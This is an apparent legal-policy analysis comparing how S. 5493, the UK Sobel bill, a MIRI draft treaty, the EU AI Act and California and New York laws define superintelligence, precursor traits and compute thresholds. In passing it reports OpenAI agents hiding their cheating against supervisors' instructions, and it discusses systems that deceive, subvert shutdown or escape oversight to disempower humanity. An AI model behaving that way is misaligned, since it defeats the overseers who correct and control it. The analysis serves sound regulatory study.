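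Under the danger test, a specialised system could qualify if it was good enough at hacking and manipulating people, even if it was good at little else. Many copies of a human-level system might also qualify if together they could seize power. The test requires a system to be able to both plan and execute, so a chatbot that could write a plausible plan but could not act on it should fall outside it.

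Nobody can safely run this test in the real world, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and expert opinion. "Undermining the U.S. government" also sounds much less serious than disempowering humanity. Taken alone, it might describe a program that floods social media with lies about an election. A court would probably reject that reading, because the word "including" makes undermining the government an example of disempowering humanity, but prosecutors could still argue for it.

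On the same day, Sanders's office said the act would also outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The summary instead treats that ability as a fault to be removed under the proposed new agency's supervision, so the two descriptions differ on whether a model that could resist being switched off would be illegal.

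The distinction matters because the agency would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If the threshold were at or just below human level, this could mean destroying products that millions of people were using.

### The wording of S. 5493

Three press reports differ in how they describe the definition in the bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning breadth. Roll Call's wording is "exceeds human cognition across domains". *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the most specific version, in which the system must exceed human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". All three also report a danger test, joined to the performance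 test by "or".

None of these reports mentions systems that someone could easily modify. The sponsors may have dropped that phrase, or the reporters may have left it out to save space. The table compares the three definitions, using these reports for S. 5493 and Legisletter for S. 2938.

| | S. 2938 (2025) | Summary (3 September 2026) | S. 5493, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Match or exceed | Match or exceed | Exceed |
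| Comparator | Humans, unspecified | Humans, unspecified | Humans, unspecified |
| Breadth | Most domains | Broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Long autonomous operation | Required | Not required | No requirement reported |
| Self-modification | Potential ability required | Not required | A separate banned trait |
| Danger test | None | Disempowering humanity | Destroying or disempowering humanity |
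| Conditions joined by | And | Or | Or |
| Penalty for building it | None | Up to 20 years | Up to 20 years in some cases |

The effect of removing "match", which looks like the largest change, depends on how one measures performance. In ordinary speech, one person matches another if they are about equally good, so a model that scores 69% on a test matches a person who scores 70% but does not exceed that person. Removing "match" therefore excludes models that tie with a person or fall just short, but still includes a model that is only slightly better.

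Proving such a small lead is difficult. Suppose people score 70% on a test of 1,000 questions and a model scores 71%. The standard error of the model's score, which shows how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

A lead of one point could easily be luck. To rule out luck at the 95% level researchers often use, testers would need about 8,000 questions, and more if the human score was also uncertain. They would then have to repeat this in one domain after another. Prosecutors could have called the result a match under the September summary, but a tie helps the defence under S. 5493.

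The change from "a broad range" to "most" also helps developers. "Most" means more than half, so the prosecution has to establish what makes up the whole, and the defence can point to everything that nobody tested. The phrase "domains or tasks" partly offsets this advantage. Suppose a model outperforms people at programming, accounting and translation but not at most other subjects. It does not meet the definition if each subject counts once, but it could if a prosecutor instead counts tasks and lists thousands from programming and only a few dozen from philosophy.

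### Who "human" refers to

Neither bill specifies which humans a system has to match or exceed, and the choice of humans can affect the result more than the choice of verb. Suppose a court has agreed on a list of 100 equally important domains. Model A outperforms the median professional in 45 of them, equals that professional in 20 and does worse in 35. It beats the best living specialist in 15 domains and does worse in the other 85. Model B, released a year later, outperforms the median professional in 60 domains, equals that professional in 15 and does worse in 25. It beats the best living specialist in 20 and does worse in the other 80.

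The numbers in this table show how many domains count towards the performance test under each wording.

| Wording | Comparator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Median professional | 65: met | 75: met |
| S. 2938 | Best specialist | 15: not met | 20: not met |
| Summary | Median professional | 65: met | 75: met |
| Summary | Best specialist | 15: arguable | 20: arguable |
| S. 5493 | Median professional | 45: not met | 60: met |
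| S. 5493 | Best specialist | 15: not met | 20: not met |

If the comparator is the median professional, the September redraft changes the result for Model A, which the summary covers and S. 5493 does not. The redraft does not change the result for Model B with that comparator. Building Model B is illegal if "human" means an ordinary professional, but legal if it means the best specialist. Comparing the models with the median member of the public would raise both totals further.

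"Human capabilities" could also reasonably mean those of humanity as a whole, including things people can only do together, such as designing an airliner. A system would then have to outdo whole professions and institutions to meet the definition. Developers would welcome this reading, but it fits badly with a bill whose sponsors wanted to act early.

### Superintelligence or AGI?

The obvious complaint about the September summary is that it used "superintelligence" to mean AGI. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the usual definition, a system that "exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains". The summary's definition could cover even a system slightly below the human level, if someone could easily improve it.

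The wording matters because someone who supports a ban on machines far beyond human ability may not support a ban on machines that do an accountant's job as well as an accountant. The same complaint applies to the word "match" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though the bill's autonomy and self-modification conditions bring its definition closer to what people usually fear.

S. 5493 only partly resolves the complaint. To meet the performance test, a system must now do better than people in most domains, but the reports mention no minimum margin. If "human" means a typical skilled adult, a system could meet the test by being very slightly better in 51 domains out of 100. On Google DeepMind's scale, such a system could still be "competent AGI", three levels below superhuman.

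A developer might ask the court to consider the bill's title. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under a law against chemical weapons. She had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The statutory definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover the chemicals, but the Supreme Court ruled for Bond, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them a chemical weapon. By the same reasoning, a court could refuse to treat a slightly above-average office assistant as a superintelligence.

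That argument might fail. The Court in *Bond* was also reluctant to let federal law take over a local assault case, a concern that hardly applies to the largest AI companies. Three justices agreed with the result but rejected this way of reading the statute. If the sponsors deliberately set a low threshold, a judge may also conclude that Congress intended it.

The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" is changing too. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now calls its general AI work "super intelligence efforts" on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026. If the word comes to mean any AI, its ordinary meaning can't help a court narrow the definition.

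### Why the sponsors might want a low threshold

The sponsors' main concern is losing control of AI, which could happen before a system surpasses the best people at everything. For example, in the Hugging Face attack, which Sanders cited when he announced the proposal, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios.

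Sanders told reporters that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic, and said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes this would accept banning a few harmless systems by mistake in order to stop a dangerous one.

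Acting early also has a practical advantage, because if a law applied only to systems far beyond human ability, the authorities might have to enforce it against a system that could outwit them. Developers cannot always predict what a training run will produce, so a threshold set exactly where the danger begins leaves no room for error. AI that can do AI research might also progress quickly from human-level to far superhuman ability. The sponsors believe this process has begun. In their press release of 23 September, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

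These are good reasons to supervise AI early, but weaker reasons to classify human-level AI as superintelligence and imprison people for building it. A low threshold could also cover useful AI. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A system that outperforms people only at biology and chemistry would probably not meet the "most domains" test, but a general research assistant might, and it could be just as useful to a hospital.

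Under S. 5493, the sponsors also have less need for a low threshold for superintelligence than they had on 3 September. The summary already included the pause on advanced AI, and the bill adds a ban on certain precursor traits that applies before a system becomes superintelligent. However, the bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a lower threshold would make more traits count as precursors.

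## Precursor traits and computing limits in the Sanders–Casar bill

A developer could be guilty under S. 5493 even after convincing a jury that its system is far from superintelligent. The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which a system can have without being AGI or ASI. It would separately pause large training runs based on the number of calculations that go into a model, regardless of what the model can do.

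According to Reason, the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, and deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. The ban could therefore reach an investor who paid for the training or a customer who kept a downloaded copy.

### The traits

The bill lists six traits. Reason and Roll Call between them name five, which the table sorts into yes-or-no traits and matters of degree.

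| Trait | Yes-or-no or degree | What the two sides could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | "Automate" looks yes-or-no; "greatly accelerate" is a matter of degree | How much of the work the AI does, and how much time it saves |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Degree | How well defended the computers are |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Degree | Whom the AI helps, and what they could do without it |
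| Deceiving humans | Yes-or-no | Whether a false statement is a deception |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes-or-no | What counts as a function |

The word "automate" is ambiguous because research consists of many tasks. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a program that tried 12,800 designs for an image-recognition network and kept the best. The program automated one part of AI research, but it was not generally considered a step towards catastrophe.

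An AI can also automate most of the work without speeding it up very much. Suppose it does 60% of a laboratory's research, ten times faster than people did. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 46, with 40 days for the work people still do and 6 for the AI's share. A prosecutor could say that the AI has automated most of the research, while the defence could say that it has only about doubled the speed.

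Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason's writer, Del Schlangen, accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great", but points out that the word "automate" has no qualifying adverb to debate.

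Hacking ability depends on the target. A program that tries common passwords can break into a badly protected home router but not a bank. Security firms that attack their clients' networks with permission, to find weaknesses, use the same skills as unauthorized attackers. The 3 September summary from Sanders's Senate office listed "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" among the capabilities that companies would remove under an agency's supervision. The bill goes further by making hacking ability a reason to ban the system.

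In safety testing, "uplift" means how much more people can do with an AI's help than without it. If 10% of biology students can work out a dangerous step using textbooks and a search engine, and 14% can do so with a model, the uplift is four percentage points, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. The same model might give an experienced weapons scientist no uplift, so this trait needs a comparator, as the performance test does.

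Deception comes closest to a yes-or-no trait, since one successful deception proves the capacity, but this makes it very broad. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans covers Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players partly by bluffing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes the program, whose main training would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

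Self-modification has a similar problem. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk is, in a sense, modifying its own functions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by counting only changes that could defeat human control. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary of S. 5493 treats the ability to self-modify as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban.

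### The case for acting early

The reason for banning precursors is that a law that applies only once superintelligence exists may come too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulators have to act before the harm occurs. It argues that product liability and export control laws already impose liability for risky "precursor states" before a bad outcome occurs.

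A federal investigation and trial can take years, and that delay matters most for automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identifies this research as an especially consequential use of AI in science. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI could do this research by itself, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. These could improve the software without waiting for factories to make more chips, so progress might outpace society's ability to adapt.

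Drug law already punishes people over precursors. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and an ingredient of methamphetamine. Under federal law, someone who possesses it intending to make methamphetamine, or with good reason to believe that someone will, faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. But a laboratory can quickly identify pseudoephedrine, and keeping it to treat a cold is legal. The AI precursor ban, as Reason describes it, would apply whether or not anyone planned to build superintelligence.

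In the essay, the lawyer also asks for "crisp thresholds" and gives nuclear treaties as a model because they ban concrete precursors. Inspectors can weigh a precursor such as plutonium. The traits in S. 5493 are concrete in that each names a recognisable ability, but some are matters of degree, and the reports give no amounts for those.

### What "could lead to" means

The bill's general definition of a precursor is a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It specifies no probability or time limit, so it might cover a trait with an even chance of producing superintelligence within a year, or one with a one-in-a-thousand chance within fifty years.

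Experts could not easily supply the missing number. Even for automated AI research, Forethought has to weigh two opposing effects. Better AI makes the automated researchers more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. In its model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and slows down if the gain is smaller. A jury would have trouble deciding which would happen, and estimating the probability that a capacity to deceive would lead to superintelligence would be even harder.

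How much this matters depends on how the general definition relates to the list. If the listed traits count automatically, Congress has already decided that deception could lead to superintelligence, and the jury need only decide whether the system can deceive. The owner of a poker program that bluffs would then risk conviction. If prosecutors must also show that the trait could lead to superintelligence in the system on trial, the owner has a good defence, because bluffing at cards does not bring a program closer to superintelligence.

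A court would also have to decide whether the six traits are the only ones or just examples. If they are examples, a prosecutor could propose others. Long-term memory is an obvious candidate, since GPT-5 scored zero for it on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and a system that kept learning would be closer to AGI. A prosecutor could also propose almost any other trait that makes AI more capable.

Another gap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. It could mean a fully automatic cycle in which each model designs and trains its successor, or it could include a laboratory where engineers use this year's model to write much of the code for next year's and approve every step themselves. The omission may matter little for now, because prosecutors could rely on the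 trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which does not require a repeated cycle.

### The pause and the charter

A developer whose system had none of these traits might still have to stop work. The pause covers "advanced" AI, and Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A giant weather-forecasting model could exceed the 10^25 limit without being able to deceive anyone, while Pluribus, which bluffs at poker, is far below it.

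The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no deadline for either. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause on the companies the president presumably wanted to help. Developers might also go to court over whether the rules were clear enough to end the pause.

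After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department to operate, much as a national bank needs one from its federal regulator. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. According to the 3 September summary from Sanders's Senate office, companies that broke the rules could face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves a company or revokes its right to do business.

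The charter system gives developers an argument for reading the precursor traits narrowly. Nothing in the reports suggests that a charter would excuse a system with a banned trait. If every capable model can deceive people or speed up AI research to some extent, a broad reading would leave the department hardly any general-purpose systems to approve. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect, so a judge might conclude that Congress meant to ban only serious forms of each trait.

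### Counting the calculations

The compute threshold is much easier to apply than the list of traits, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The usual estimate for a language model, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

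6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This model is over the limit, so the pause would apply to it. Training it would take about 35 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of that size leaves evidence, such as electricity bills, cloud invoices and the developer's logs, that investigators can check without testing what the model can do.

Close to the limit, the result depends on what counts as training. If the developer uses 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, the estimate falls to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Suppose that the model then practises by writing a trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems and learning from them. Writing them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes six:

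(2 + 6) × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24

The total is now 1.12 × 10^25, so the model is "advanced" if the practice counts. Otherwise, it is lawful to develop during the pause. Similar disputes could arise over whether to count abandoned training runs or the computing a larger model used to produce the training data.

The formula can also overstate the computation used to train models that use only some of their parameters at a time. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the limit, but a prosecutor who put all trillion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25.

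Developers would have an incentive to stay just below the computing limit. The 3 September summary applied penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses. It is unclear whether a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would count as compliance or circumvention. Banking law has a similar rule. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Depositing $9,900 is legal, but splitting up a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime.

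### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a system that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^25 in about 27 months, so a developer could build an equally capable system without reaching the limit.

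The estimated range of five to fourteen months per halving puts the date between about a year and a half and nearly four years away. The threshold also excludes computing used after training. A model can often solve harder problems with more time to work on each one, and that extra computing doesn't add to the count of training operations.

Lowering the limit from time to time would help, and the head of the new department would have the power to redefine "advanced" AI. But a lower limit would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities, many of them training models nowhere near the frontier. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, calls a ban on new data centres a "blunt regulation of an ASI precursor" because it restricts one ingredient and leaves developers free to look for other routes. A compute limit is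 better targeted because it applies to particular training runs rather than to buildings that also host email and films, but it too restricts only one ingredient.

A system trained with less computing power than the limits in S. 5493 would escape the bill's pause and charter requirement, but it would still be subject to the bans on superintelligence and precursor traits. This gap is therefore less serious than it would be in a law that relied on computing limits alone. As training becomes more efficient, though, the bill would rely more on its definitions of superintelligence and precursor traits, which are the hardest to apply.

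### Casar's narrower proposal

In November 2026 Casar suggested a law banning only recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X early in the month, and in an interview released on 11 November he called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the new Congress, according to Reason. He thought it might even attract Republican support.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar bill. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties, until the federal government had safeguards in place, according to a CNBC report described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

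A bill of this kind could avoid comparing AI with "humans", and it would not cover poker programs or spam filters. It would also focus on the trait most directly connected to superintelligence. But the offence would depend entirely on a term that S. 5493 leaves undefined. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, where the closest thing to a definition is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

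If the skinny bill reused that wording, it might not be much narrower for the largest AI companies, because Casar and Sanders have said that today's models can already automate research. It would mainly help developers whose systems can deceive people or break into computers but contribute little to AI research.

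## Definitions in the UK bill, a draft treaty and laws in force

Many of the problems with the Senate definitions come from comparing AI with "humans" without specifying which humans or which tasks. Lawmakers can avoid this comparison. A bill in the UK Parliament defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security, while the main AI laws in Europe, California and New York rely mostly on how much computing was used to train a model.

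### The Sobel bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the UK bill on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI published a full text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, before Sobel introduced the bill, so some details may have changed. The definition seems to have stayed almost the same, because Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted it in September with only "capabilities" changed to "capability".

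Under this definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The system must also be able to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Nearly all modern AI meets this condition, though simple software does not.

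Under this definition, a jury would not need to decide whether "human" means a typical adult or the best specialist. A system that outperformed every living doctor and chemist would be legal if it could not seriously threaten national security. A program that was good only at breaking into military networks might count as superintelligent, although few researchers would call it that. Still, the definition fits the danger Sobel described to MPs, of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

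The list of authorities does not include Parliament, the courts or the National Health Service. In 2017 the WannaCry computer worm disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England. An AI that could cause similar disruption on a larger scale would meet the definition only if the prosecution could link the damage to a listed authority, perhaps by arguing that the government could no longer run the health service.

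The definition also omits autonomy. If a hostile state could use an AI to disable police communications, a prosecutor could argue that the AI was superintelligent even though people gave it every order. The defence could reply that the threat came from those people and not from the AI's own capabilities. But ControlAI's draft requires other abilities to be exercised "independently", so a court might infer that the omission here was deliberate. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with a narrower definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

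The Sanders–Casar bill also has a danger test, but it requires the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. The UK bill's threshold, serious damage to one country's security, is much lower. The UK test would be hard to prove for the same reasons as the American one, and the word "can" does not specify how likely the damage must be or what defences the authorities are assumed to have.

### Precursors in the UK draft

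ControlAI's draft restricts the resources, skills and research that could lead to superintelligence. Computing power is the only resource it names. The Home Secretary could require major suppliers, such as cloud companies, to record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

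The draft names four skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- obtaining enough money to buy services or other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human control. Unlike S. 5493, the draft does not ban a system merely for having a precursor skill. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against making their systems materially better at such a skill. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. The Home Secretary could set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but a defendant could dispute that evidence.

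The manipulation skill is narrower than the American trait of deceiving humans. Pluribus, a poker program, can bluff people out of their money, but it lacks the manipulation skill because the draft excludes capabilities materially limited by the kind of action involved, and Pluribus can influence only how people play poker. The draft also excludes persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects.

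The financial skill is much broader. Suppose a hedge fund has an adaptive trading program that earns enough without supervision to rent its own servers. If the fund deliberately makes the program better at this, it is improving a precursor skill. The draft treats activities designed to improve these skills as designed to facilitate superintelligence, which is the most serious offence in the bill. The fund could argue that a precursor skill, under the general definition, must indicate that a system is close to superintelligence, and that better share trading does not. A prosecutor could answer that the draft requires the Home Secretary to list the financial skill, so Parliament has already decided the question.

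This weakens the main advantage of defining superintelligence by danger. The definition sets a fairly high threshold, but a prosecutor could win a conviction for facilitating superintelligence without showing that any system had come close to meeting it.

The draft is more precise about automated AI research, which it bans outright. The ban applies if AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI write all its code as long as its engineers approved the plans first. Press reports describe no such condition in S. 5493's ban on "automating" AI research. The UK draft does not specify how careful the approval must be. It discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four skills but not for research, so a laboratory might stay within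 the law even if a manager approved its plans without reading them.

### Offences and penalties in the UK draft

Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development, would be a crime if done intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. That phrase covers people who failed to consider a substantial risk as well as those who knew about it and went ahead, provided a reasonable person with the same expertise would have acted differently. The court would presume the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system would also be a crime.

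Under the UK bill, an individual could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the Sanders–Casar bill. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater, the same figures as in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, which for the same company would be about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate relevant model weights, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

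The same penalties apply to automated AI research. Concealing information from the authorities or obstructing inspectors carries up to two years in prison. Failing to take the required precautions carries only a fine, and the Home Secretary would set the maximum. The section on that fine mistakenly refers to the subsection on when the Home Secretary must review the rules. British courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they are more cautious about doing so in criminal law, so Parliament would need to fix this one.

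Employees could be liable as well as companies. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would be treated as having committed it, unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were taking part, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The offences cover only activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its organisation is there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might therefore be liable for a model trained on computers in another country.

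### The bill's progress in Parliament

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech proposing a new law. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) lists the request for permission to introduce the bill among that day's decisions. Few bills of this kind become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually need the government's support.

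The UK government does not support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to change his mind. They also wanted him to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, describes the government as open to narrower measures against national security risks.

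The Commons was due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November. But the bill is not listed for that day in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), and it is not on UK Parliament's list for 4 December. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a separate debate on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not yet debated Sobel's bill beyond his short speech.

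### A draft treaty based on computing power

Sobel's bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, had already drafted an agreement for one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

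They do compare AI with people. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and AGI as systems that perform at the human level across all cognitive domains. Taken literally, "all" is even stricter than Bostrom's "practically every field", since a system that failed at one task would not qualify. This matters little for their limits on training, which depend on the number of calculations:

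- Up to 10^22, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval and the coalition monitors the training.
- Above 10^24, the training is prohibited.

The upper limit is a tenth of the one that triggers the pause in S. 5493. It would prohibit new training runs on the scale of some models already public in 2025. For example, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that was too high could be disastrous. They want the prohibition to stop progress before there is AGI that can automate AI research.

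States would also have to prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 million seconds

Reaching the upper limit would take a hundred times as long, or about five years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that needed approval but would struggle to train a prohibited one. That could change if better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computing power.

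For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research, including work on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but deciding whether a new training method advances towards superintelligence requires judging what superintelligence is and how developers might reach it. A state that made such research a crime would need to define it more exactly than the agreement does.

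### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. It defines "general-purpose" AI models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not require human-level performance, so models that fall short of AGI can qualify.

Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but its developer can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also put a model in the group if its training took less computing but it has an equivalent impact, considering factors such as its number of business users.

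A capability standard based on the best existing models moves as those models improve. That would be awkward in a criminal ban, because a company could break the law by keeping up with its competitors. Under the AI Act, a company whose model meets the standard only takes on more duties. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

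### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point that could be disputed under S. 5493. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

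The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. These numbers make the definition more precise than "serious damage" to national security, though the probability of such an incident is still hard to estimate.

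SB 53 also treats deception more narrowly than S. 5493 does. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is a civil fine of $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The maximum civil fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law uses the terms AGI or superintelligence, and neither makes it a crime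 to build a powerful model.

The previous section's example of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations shows how much the thresholds differ. MIRI's agreement would prohibit training it, and S. 5493 would pause its development. In the EU, it would be legal but presumed to carry systemic risk. In California and New York, it would be too small to count as a frontier model.

### AGI in the US defence act

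Congress has used the term AGI in a law, but not to restrict AI companies. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee's job includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing the progress of rival countries and proposing how the department should use and control such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

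As with "superintelligence" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, no penalty depends on the term, so the committee can use a loose definition or consider several.

### Triggers and penalties compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The entries for the Sobel bill use ControlAI's draft.

| Instrument | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel bill | Ability to seriously damage UK security by defeating human authorities; also automated AI research and improving precursor skills | Life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines | Introduced 8 September 2026; no government support |
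| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations; more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites; research towards superintelligence | For states to set in their own laws | Proposal only |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | The greater of €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
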